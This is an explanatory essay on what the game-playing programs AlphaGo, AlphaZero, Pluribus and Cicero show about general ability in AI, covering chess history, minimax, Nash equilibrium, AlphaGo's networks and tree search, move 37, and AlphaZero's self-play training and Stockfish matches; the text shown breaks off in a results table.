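# What AlphaGo, Pluribus and Cicero show about general ability in AI

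## Games as tests of intelligence, and the meanings of "general"

AlphaGo, Pluribus and Cicero are computer programs that reached or passed expert human play at three games between 2016 and 2022. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, plays the board game Go. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, plays six-player poker. Cicero, from Facebook's parent company Meta, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before they move. Researchers had used games to measure machine intelligence for decades before these programs existed, and had disagreed for about as long over what a win proves. Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. A program that plays superb Go may be unable to do anything else, even if the method behind it works on many other problems.

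### Why games

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950). He conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped it would serve as a "wedge" into others, including telephone routing, translation between languages and logical deduction. He thought chess a suitable starting point because its rules define both the permitted moves and the goal, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and it proceeds in discrete steps, as a digital computer does. Chess also appealed to him because people generally believed that playing it well required thinking. If a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they meant by "thinking".

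Games also have human experts against whom programs can be compared. Tournament chess players have numerical ratings, which the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's recommended as a measure of machine progress. Researchers call a program superhuman if it beats the best humans they test it against, and human-level if it falls within the range of skilled players. Both labels apply only under the conditions of the test. Programs can also practice without human opponents, playing as many games as their computers have time for.

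All of this is also true of checkers and Go, which have equally strict rules. In the historical study *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) attributes the field's attachment to chess partly to culture. Chess had an international network of enthusiasts, a large archive of games recorded in a notation that programmers could easily convert for a machine, and prestige. The Computer History Museum traces that prestige to a Western philosophical tradition that ranked logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social forms of intelligence, and that shaped the outlook of AI's founders.

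### The basic terms, by way of chess

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each available action in each situation. Shannon used the older word "strategy" and gave two deliberately bad examples: always playing the first legal move on a numbered list, and picking a legal move at random.

A program can do better by search, which means working out the consequences of its possible moves before choosing one. In principle, a program could play perfect chess by search alone. But Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand combinations of a move and a reply, and that a game has about 40 such pairs. That makes about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the opening position, and a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

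So the program has to stop early and judge the positions it has reached. A value function does this by estimating the result a player can expect from a given situation. Shannon's version counted nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, then subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move.

In Shannon's illustration of how search and the value function work together, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions from White's point of view. It assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and the program plays the first. Programmers call this minimax because it maximises the score over one's own moves and minimises it over the opponent's.

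Shannon took his piece values from chess lore and guessed the rest. A program can instead learn its policy or value function by reinforcement learning, training by trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. Training in which the program plays against copies of itself is called self-play. In a game, the reward is the result, which a few lines of code can determine. A training signal that a program can check exactly is called a verifiable reward. The validity of a proof in formal logic can also serve as a verifiable reward, but the quality of an essay can't, because no program can settle it exactly.

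### The hope for chess, and Deep Blue

Some of the founders of AI expected chess to be more than a convenient exercise. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program in the late 1950s, argued in 1958 that the game was simple enough to formalise but complicated enough to be theoretically interesting. Ensmenger quotes Simon's larger claim that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". When the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod was asked in 1965 to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, he called the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists had used to work out much of their science.

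Shannon distinguished a "type A" chess program, which examines every continuation to a fixed depth, from a "type B" program, which follows only the promising ones, as a human player does. He preferred type B and expected type A to be slow and weak. But type A was easy to write and hard to break, and it improved as computers got faster. Only its value function needed any knowledge of chess, and everything else was mechanical. Ensmenger recounts that after a type A program won the first computer chess championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned type B.

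In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The following month John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, reviewed a book on computer chess. His review, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), was unimpressed by what the field had learned from chess. He complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have done if geneticists had spent their careers breeding fruit flies for racing: "we would have very fast fruit flies". He named three things that human players do and the winning programs did not. People ignore most moves, dismiss a move because a similar one failed in a parallel position, and split the board into regions, thinking about each before considering how they interact. (McCarthy later added that Deep Blue did ignore some moves deep in its search.) Computing power had made up for all three in chess, where a position offers about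 40 moves. Go offers up to 361, and he thought that no program could play it well without dividing up the board.

Other critics went further, saying that Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all because it searched blindly through millions of positions. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, rejected that argument. He wrote that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from small operations that are not themselves intelligent, whether in neurons or computer chips. A grandmaster also cannot tell by introspection what his brain is doing when the right move "just occurs" to him. McDermott's own criticism was that Deep Blue was too narrow. It could win a chess game but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He called it "a little bit" intelligent.

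McDermott's reply refutes the charge of blindness but does not answer McCarthy's complaint, which was about what anyone had learned about thinking by building the machine. Fifteen years later, Ensmenger argued that computer chess had produced few theoretical insights and had drawn researchers away from more generalisable work. It is harder to say whether those researchers would have made more progress without chess.

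### Go, poker and Diplomacy

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The Asia Society describes Go as a game about the mastery of territory, with rules that a beginner can grasp quickly and complexities that can take a lifetime to learn.

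In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared, face-up cards. There are four rounds of betting, one before any shared card appears and the others as the shared cards come out. At each turn a player folds, matches the current bet or raises it. The pot goes to the best hand, or to the last player left if everyone else has folded, so a player with a bad hand can win by bluffing. "No-limit" means that players may bet everything they have in front of them. In the version Pluribus played, bets could be any whole-dollar amount from $100 to $10,000.

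In Diplomacy, each of seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War and tries to capture a majority of the supply centres on the map. An attack usually needs the support of other units, so players need allies to make much progress. They talk in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and no agreement is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper in which Meta's Diplomacy team (2022) introduced Cicero, stresses this mixture of cooperation and competition, conducted in ordinary language. *Human level full press Diplomacy: some bare facts*, a forum post from the day of Cicero's announcement, points out that simultaneous moves also require players to reason about what the others think of them. A variant called "no press" forbids all communication.

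| | Go | Six-player hold'em | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Hidden information | None | Each player's two cards | Private talks; orders until the reveal |
| Cooperation | None | Against the rules | Needed in practice, never binding |
| Language | No part in play | No part in the program's play | Central |

In Go, both players see the whole state of the game, so it is a game of perfect information, while poker is a game of imperfect information because players hide their cards. This changes what a good policy looks like. In principle, a Go player loses nothing by always making the same best move in a given position. But if a poker player always bets big on strong hands and never on weak ones, opponents soon learn to fold to the big bets, so the player has to mix in some big bets on weak hands and smaller ones on strong hands.

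### Equilibrium, and where its guarantee ends

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of why players need to mix their choices. Anyone who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices and switches to paper. If a player instead picks each option at random with probability one third, a win, a loss and a draw are equally likely whatever the opponent does, and the average result is zero. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call a set of strategies with this property, one per player, a Nash equilibrium.

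Rock-paper-scissors is also a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain equals the other's loss. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on Pluribus, state that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in such a game is guaranteed not to lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players alternate sides. This guarantee matters a great deal for AI.

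Suppose both players in a two-player zero-sum game use equilibrium strategies, and the player in the first seat wins an average of *v* per game (*v* may be negative). By the definition of equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by switching strategies. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, switching cannot reduce the first player's winnings either. The first player therefore wins at least *v* on average against any opponent. By the same argument, the equilibrium strategy for the second seat wins at least −*v* on average, so a player who uses these strategies and alternates between the seats averages at least zero.

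In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but not that they will win. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. This matters less in complicated games, because opponents make mistakes and a player using an equilibrium strategy profits from them without having to look for them. According to Brown and Sandholm, every earlier program with superhuman results in checkers, chess, Go or two-player poker came from trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than from finding a particular opponent's weaknesses.

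The argument fails at its middle step when there is a third player. One opponent can then change strategy in a way that loses money for both himself and the equilibrium player, and the third player gains what they lose. Players may also choose strategies from different equilibria that don't form an equilibrium together, which Brown and Sandholm illustrate with the Lemonade Stand Game. Several sellers simultaneously choose spots on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three sellers on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so is 1, 5 and 9. If one seller computes the first equilibrium and goes to 12 while another computes the second and goes to 1, they end up side by side, even though both computed correctly. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium together.

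No known algorithm can also efficiently find an equilibrium in general outside two-player zero-sum games, and zero-sum games with three or more players are no exception. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't cover six-player poker or seven-player Diplomacy, and Brown and Sandholm judged Pluribus by whether it beat strong humans in practice.

### Three senses of "general", and a question about pace

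People who call a game-playing program general, or deny that it is, may be making any of several claims, each of which needs different evidence.

Reuse of a method means that the same algorithm can learn a different task when trained from scratch. Flash cards are general in this way, since one student can use them to learn Spanish vocabulary and another to learn the bones of the hand, though neither learns the other's material. Shannon's "wedge" was a hope of this kind, that the techniques of a chess program would carry over to telephone exchanges and translation. Researchers test for this kind of generality by retraining the algorithm on a new problem and seeing how much of it they have to change.

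A trained system has breadth if it can perform many tasks without being retrained for each. A good handyman, for example, can fix a tap, hang a door and replace a socket in one afternoon without taking a course between jobs. McDermott found this breadth missing in Deep Blue. In people, chess skill seems to indicate breadth because anyone who plays well can also hold a conversation and pick up the chess pieces, and observers of human players never had reason to treat these abilities as separate.

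Skill transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. For example, an Italian speaker will usually learn Spanish faster than a classmate who speaks only English. The comparison with a classmate who studied for the same number of hours is needed to distinguish transfer from ordinary learning. Breadth does not imply transfer, because a handyman may have learned plumbing and carpentry separately, with neither helping the other.

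A program can be evidence of how fast the field is moving without being general in any of these ways. If it succeeds earlier than expected, people may reasonably expect the next advance sooner, though the result doesn't show whether the program can do other kinds of task. In chess, people misjudged the pace in both directions. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. McDermott told his introductory AI class in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following spring.

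## AlphaGo: how a program beat the best Go players

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It combined a tree search with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts to fit examples. DeepMind's team had introduced the program six weeks before the match in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which described one kind of network that selects moves and another that evaluates positions.

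### Why brute force fails

A Go position has about 250 legal moves on average, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80. These averages give roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10¹²⁰ for chess. There are fewer positions than games because many games pass through the same positions, but *AlphaGo and game-playing* (Grosse, Maddison and colleagues, 2020) still gives the number of legal Go positions as about 10¹⁷⁰.

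Go programs also struggled on a small 9-by-9 board, though, so size is not the main obstacle. A chess program can get a fair idea of who is ahead by counting the pieces, but in Go all the stones are alike, and it is hard to tell who is winning until late in the game. Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, predicted in 2002 that nobody would ever find a simple yet reasonable evaluation function for Go. AlphaGo did not prove him wrong, since its value function is a complex network with 13 layers.

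### Monte Carlo tree search

From 2006 programmers used a method that didn't require a value function. To judge a position, the program plays the game from there to the end, choosing moves quickly and partly at random, and records who won. Programmers call this a playout or rollout. The program averages the results of many playouts to estimate the position's value, which requires only the rules of the game.

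The estimate can be badly wrong, because random play is very weak. Suppose White has one reply that saves the game and forty that lose it. A White player choosing at random will nearly always miss the saving reply, so the position will look excellent for Black.

Monte Carlo tree search corrects for this by concentrating on the moves that have done well so far. The program stores a tree of positions that branches out from the current one, and for each move in the tree it records the number of visits and the average result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) divides each round of AlphaGo's search, called a simulation, into four stages:

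1. Select: starting from the current position, follow promising moves down the tree to its edge.
2. Expand: add a new position there.
3. Evaluate: estimate the value of the position at the edge.
4. Back up: update the average of every move on the path.

In the example, White's saving reply does better than the other forty, so the program visits it more and more often, and Black's average falls towards its true value. Grosse and colleagues cite a proof that the estimates converge on the values under perfect play as the number of simulations grows, but a program in a real game has to stop long before they converge. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), programs of this type reached amateur level and then stalled below professional strength.

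### Learning from human games, then from self-play

DeepMind's work on Go networks began in 2014 with an argument from Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. An expert can pick out a good set of moves in half a second, which is long enough for the visual cortex to process the board but too short for complex reasoning. Neural networks were already nearly as good as people at recognising images, so a network might also learn to pick out good moves from the board.

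The team took about 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server, and split them into nearly 30 million positions, each paired with the move the human player chose. Training a policy network to give those moves a high probability took about three weeks on 50 processors. McAllester (2017), in *AlphaGo*, reports that the network's top choice matched the human move in 57.0% of positions not used in training. The best earlier result by another group was 44.4%. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) estimates that the network alone played at about amateur 3 dan, well above the average club player but well below a professional.

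The team wanted the network to win games rather than just predict human moves, so they made a copy of it and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because a network that plays only its latest version can become too specialised in beating it. After each game, training made the network's moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. This also discourages the good moves in a lost game, but the errors tend to cancel out over many games, and the team could run a million a day. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move while the network did no search.

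The value network was harder to train. Grosse and colleagues, whose co-author Chris Maddison designed and trained AlphaGo's early networks, write that the team first trained it to predict the winner from positions in the KGS games, and that this failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so millions of positions amounted to only 160,000 independent examples. The team then had the improved policy network play millions of games against itself and took one position from each. The value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million such positions after a week of training on 50 GPUs (graphics chips, which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks).

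The large networks were too slow for playouts. One took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so a playout of 200 moves would have lasted 0.6 seconds. The team therefore trained another, much simpler policy on small patterns of stones from human games. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, fast enough to play about 1,000 complete games per second on each processing thread.

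### One step of the search

AlphaGo's search uses the policy network's probability for each move, called the prior, to decide where to look. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* writes out the selection rule for AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, and AlphaGo's rule combined the same quantities. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move *a* with the highest score:

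score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the move so far, *P*(*a*) is its prior, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the program has visited it, and *N* is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a high prior, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. Older programs had a similar bonus but no prior, so they had to spend time on every legal move.

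This example uses invented numbers. It has three candidate moves after 100 visits, with *c* = 1 and results on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

| Move | Average result *Q* | Prior *P* | Visits *n* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.60 × 10 / 71 = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 26 | 0.30 × 10 / 27 = 0.11 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 × 10 / 5 = 0.20 | 0.25 |

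The program follows C, although A has the better average and a prior six times as high, because four visits are too few to rule C out. When it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, it evaluates it in two ways and mixes the results. In the notation of *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, the value network's estimate is *v*, the result of one fast playout is *z*, and λ sets the mixture:

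*V* = (1 − λ) × *v* + λ × *z*

AlphaGo used λ = 0.5. If the value network gives +0.30 and the playout ends in a loss, the mixed value is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. Averaging this with the four earlier results for C lowers C's *Q* from 0.05 to −0.03. C's score drops to about 0.14, and the next simulation goes to A.

When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because a rarely visited move may have a high average by luck.

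AlphaGo took its priors from the network that imitated humans, even though the self-play network was stronger. The team found that AlphaGo played better this way, and guessed that the self-play network focused too narrowly on the best moves, while human play covers a broader range. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) notes that the value network, by contrast, did better when it was derived from the self-play policy.

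### Tests against programs and Fan Hui

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. *Monster Machine Cracks the Game of Go*, a news report reposted on Little Green Footballs, puts the count at 494 wins in 495 games. Those programs played at amateur level, so the result showed that AlphaGo was much stronger than they were, but not how it would do against a professional.

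DeepMind tested that in October 2015 at its London office, where AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap before. Fan was ranked professional 2 dan, on a scale that goes up to 9.

The team also removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. Without search, the networks played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs. With search but no playouts (λ = 0), AlphaGo was still better than every other Go program. With playouts but no value network (λ = 1), it was weaker than with the value network alone, and an equal mixture of the two evaluations was strongest. The value network reflects the play of a strong policy but can misjudge an unusual position, while a playout starts from the exact position on the board but continues with weak moves.

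*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned the program's settings automatically by playing it against itself. In later design cycles, the tuning moved away from the equal mixture and gave more and more weight to the value network, and the team eventually dropped playouts altogether. When the team let the mixture vary over the game, the best formula favoured the value network in the opening and playouts near the end, when fewer moves remain to be simulated and there are fewer chances for error.

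### The match with Lee Sedol

Lee was a 9 dan professional with 18 international titles. He and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. In each game, each player had two hours of main thinking time, then three extra periods of 60 seconds. Lee won the fourth game and AlphaGo won the other four. Every game ended in a resignation.

The program had improved since October. Chen and colleagues had tuned its search twice, and each time the tuned version won 63% to 64% of games against the untuned one. They also optimised a formula for dividing up the thinking time, which gave the most time to moves around move 150, when AlphaGo's games against itself tended to be decided. With this formula it won 66.5% of its games against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move. These gains were measured against near-copies of the same program, so they don't translate directly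 into gains against a human.

The hardware changed too. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes AlphaGo running on 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs. That was the single-machine version. DeepMind played Fan Hui with a larger version that used 176 GPUs spread over many machines. The team then moved to tensor processing units, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. Chen and colleagues write that these faster chips improved AlphaGo's play by a large margin. The version that played Lee used 48 tensor processing units.

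Five games against one opponent is a small sample. If two players are equally strong, a given one of them will win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. So the match is good evidence that AlphaGo was at least close to the best human players, and weaker evidence that it was clearly better than them. AlphaGo's result does meet the definition of superhuman, under tournament conditions.

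In game two AlphaGo, playing Black, made the most famous move of the match. Move 37 placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals of the time would rarely have played this move so early. DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. He calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. His claim is hard to verify, since both players chose their later moves knowing that the stone was there.

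Lee changed the course of game four at move 78, when he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board and AlphaGo answered badly. Hassabis wrote during the match that AlphaGo's mistake came at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87. For several moves, the program was relying on a badly wrong estimate of its position.

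DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing move 78 at about one in ten thousand. This low estimate could have hurt AlphaGo because its search applies the selection rule to both players' moves. A reply with a tiny prior gets few visits, so the search may not reveal how strong it is until it has been played. But a low prior alone doesn't explain AlphaGo's bad answer at move 79, because move 78 was already on the board by then. The value network or the playouts must also have misjudged the resulting positions. Although AlphaGo beat Lee in the other four games, it could still go badly wrong in a position that its training had not prepared it for.

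### Was move 37 creative?

The main evidence people cite for AlphaGo's creativity is another probability of one in ten thousand. In a text published by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui writes that AlphaGo calculated this as the chance of a player selecting move 37. He attributes the move to a style free of the tradition and teaching of human play.

The figure is an estimate, from the policy network that learned from the KGS games, of how likely a human would be to play the move. It supports the claim that AlphaGo was not copying, because a program that simply played the likeliest human move would never have chosen this one. But a low probability doesn't make a move good. About 325 points were empty at that stage, and the network assigns most of its probability to a handful of them, while many of the rest are unlikely because they are bad moves.

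AlphaGo chose move 37 by the same procedure as every other move, but move 37 stood out because the search preferred it despite its low prior. With the invented constant *c* = 1 from the example above, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 simulations and 0.1 after a million. The search would therefore come to such a move late, and would keep returning to it only if the value network and the playouts kept giving it good results. The actual numbers would differ, partly because Chen and colleagues also tuned a setting that flattens or sharpens the network's probabilities.

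Fan's explanation is therefore only half right. AlphaGo learned a great deal from human games, which supplied the priors for its search, the fast playout policy and the starting point for self-play. Its independence came from the later stages, when it learned from the results of games and checked its options by search. Chance also played a part. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the training involved several random choices, so a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might not have played the move.

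Move 37 was creative if "creative" means producing something good that experts would not have thought of, and the program's own probabilities are fair evidence that it was. They are not evidence that AlphaGo had an idea in the way a human player does, or that it could produce anything new outside Go. Hassabis calls the move a glimpse of creativity, but his stricter test for true creativity is inventing a game as deep as Go.

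### What was specific to Go, and what the program could do

Scientific American judged that AlphaGo's algorithms contained no genuinely novel insights, and that its designers had combined known techniques with superb engineering. This criticism is encouraging for the question of generality, because reinforcement learning, neural networks and tree search were already known from other problems. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) presented games as a testing ground for smarter and more flexible algorithms, hoping to reuse the method elsewhere.

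But the 2016 version of AlphaGo relied on several things that a new problem might not offer. One was the archive of human games, which the team needed for the priors and for a starting point for self-play. The later AlphaGo Zero did not need human games.

Another was a set of input features that people had designed. For each of the board's 361 points, the networks received 48 numbers, including how many neighbouring points were empty, how many enemy stones a move there would capture and how long ago a player had put a stone there. McAllester reports that with only the board and the recent moves as input, the network's accuracy at predicting human moves fell from 57.0% to 55.7%. This drop is small, but he also notes that small improvements in prediction led to large improvements in the chance of winning.

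AlphaGo also needed an exact simulator. The rules of Go determine the position that follows any move and the winner of any finished game, so the program could look ahead without error and easily play millions of practice games. Self-play, playouts, tree search and the tuning of AlphaGo's settings all depended on this. Before Chen and colleagues adopted a more efficient tuning method, they played 1,000 games for each value of each setting they tried, using 400 GPUs. A company that wanted to train a program this way to negotiate contracts or treat patients would have no such simulator, and often couldn't tell whether the program had succeeded.

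Finally, the Go board is unusually regular. Rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the game, so each position can serve as eight training examples. A local shape also works in much the same way wherever it appears, except near the edge. AlphaGo's convolutional networks apply the same pattern detectors at every point of a grid, which suits Go very well. This approach suits chess less well, because pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on particular squares.

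The trained program had almost no breadth. Besides choosing moves, it could predict what a human would play and estimate who was winning, but only for Go on a 19-by-19 board. Its policy network took in a 19-by-19 grid of Go features and output a probability for each point, so it could not take a chess position or a sentence as input. Even for Go on a smaller board, DeepMind would have had to adapt the networks and train them again. McDermott's complaint about Deep Blue, that it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, also applies to AlphaGo. AlphaGo did not learn during a match either, because DeepMind fixed the weights before play began. It therefore started game five having learned nothing from its loss in game four.

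## AlphaZero and MuZero: one algorithm trained on many games

AlphaGo relied on human games, hand-designed input features and an exact simulator. DeepMind's next three programs stopped using these one after another. AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) learned without human games. AlphaZero (December 2017) had nothing designed specially for Go, and also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero (November 2019) searched without using the rules. Each was at least as strong as the earlier program that DeepMind compared it with.

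### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and learned entirely by self-play. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes three other simplifications. The network took only the stones as input, without AlphaGo's hand-designed features. A single network with two outputs, move probabilities and a value, replaced the separate policy and value networks. The search evaluated positions with the network alone, without playouts.

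In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After three days it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 tensor processing units (TPUs) while the older version used 48. A 40-day run produced a program stronger than AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

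DeepMind expressed these gaps in Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for 400. The version that played Lee was rated about 3,700. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) rates AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, which implies that it would lose to the older program only once in several thousand games. The post also puts it more than 1,500 points above the best humans, but that comparison is indirect because the rating comes from games between programs.

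DeepMind also changed the network and the search, so the 100–0 score doesn't show how much the human games had limited AlphaGo. In its *Nature* paper, the team compared self-play more directly with training on expert games. Self-play took only a few more hours and reached a much higher level.

### Training on the results of search

All three programs learn by a cycle in which the search improves the network and the network improves the search:

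1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search like AlphaGo's, with the network's move probabilities as priors and the network's value as the evaluation at the edge of the tree.
2. For each position it stores the share of the search's visits that went to each move. These shares are a better-informed set of move probabilities than the network's own. It also stores the result of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
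3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's and its value moves towards the result.
4. The program plays new games with the updated network.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, give the loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

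*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *v* is the network's value for a position and *z* is the result of the game. For each move *a*, *p*(*a*) is the probability from the network and *π*(*a*) is the probability from the search, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term is a small penalty on large weights *θ*, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in its training games.

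Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The search makes 25%, 15% and 60% of its visits to them, because the third move turns out to be much better than the network estimated. The middle term is then 1.69, and it would fall to 0.94 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. If the network valued the position at +0.2 and the player then lost, the first term adds (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total, so next time the network will give the third move a higher probability and similar positions a lower value.

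At first the network is random, and a search guided by it is nearly useless except close to the end of a game, where simulations reach finished positions that the rules can score. The network learns to evaluate those late positions. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use those evaluations, so the network gradually learns to evaluate earlier and earlier positions. The method also makes better use of each game than AlphaGo's reinforcement learning did, because the search evaluates the options separately at every turn.

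### AlphaZero: chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features specific to Go. It used the board's symmetries to multiply its training examples, and it assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. AlphaZero stopped using symmetries because chess and shogi lack them, and it learned to predict the average result so that it could handle draws. DeepMind used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. The main exception was the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves in training, which DeepMind scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

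Chess and shogi were a real test of the design because convolutional networks suit them less well than they suit Go. Shogi is also a larger game than chess, partly because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

The preprint gives these figures for the three training runs. A plane is a board-sized grid that records one feature, such as the positions of one player's pawns.

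| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Input planes | Moves in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 119 | 4,672 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 362 | 11,259 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 17 | 362 |

The last two columns show why no single network played all three games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), which announced the full results, describes the program as "a single system" that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The algorithm was the same, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not take a shogi position as input. Each network started from random weights, so the results can't show whether learning chess would have helped with shogi. AlphaZero is strong evidence that a method can be reused across games, but it provides no evidence of breadth or skill transfer.

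The training times are short because DeepMind used so much hardware. It generated the games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs and trained the networks on 64 second-generation ones. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than five years on one chip. For the final version of the study, DeepMind trained the Go network for 13 days, equivalent to nearly 180 years on one chip if all 5,000 ran throughout.

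Before AlphaZero, programs that could play many games from a description of their rules were fairly weak. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, says AlphaZero was the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. Hassabis goes further, writing in 2026 that AlphaZero mastered "any 2-player perfect information game". DeepMind's 2018 announcement said only "potentially any", which better fits the evidence from three games.

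### The matches against Stockfish and Elmo

AlphaZero's opponent in chess was Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Stockfish evaluated positions using features that people had designed and tuned, such as king safety and pawn structure. It searched with a form of minimax that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In their 2017 match, Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72.

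The conditions left room for doubt about this result. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use less time on easy moves and more on hard ones. It ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. At its usual speed, it searches about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, or roughly four for every byte of that memory. The hardware was also hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used.

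In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game rematch between AlphaZero and Stockfish in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science*. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide this time freely among its moves. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship it had won.

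| Game | Opponent | 2017, 100 games | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
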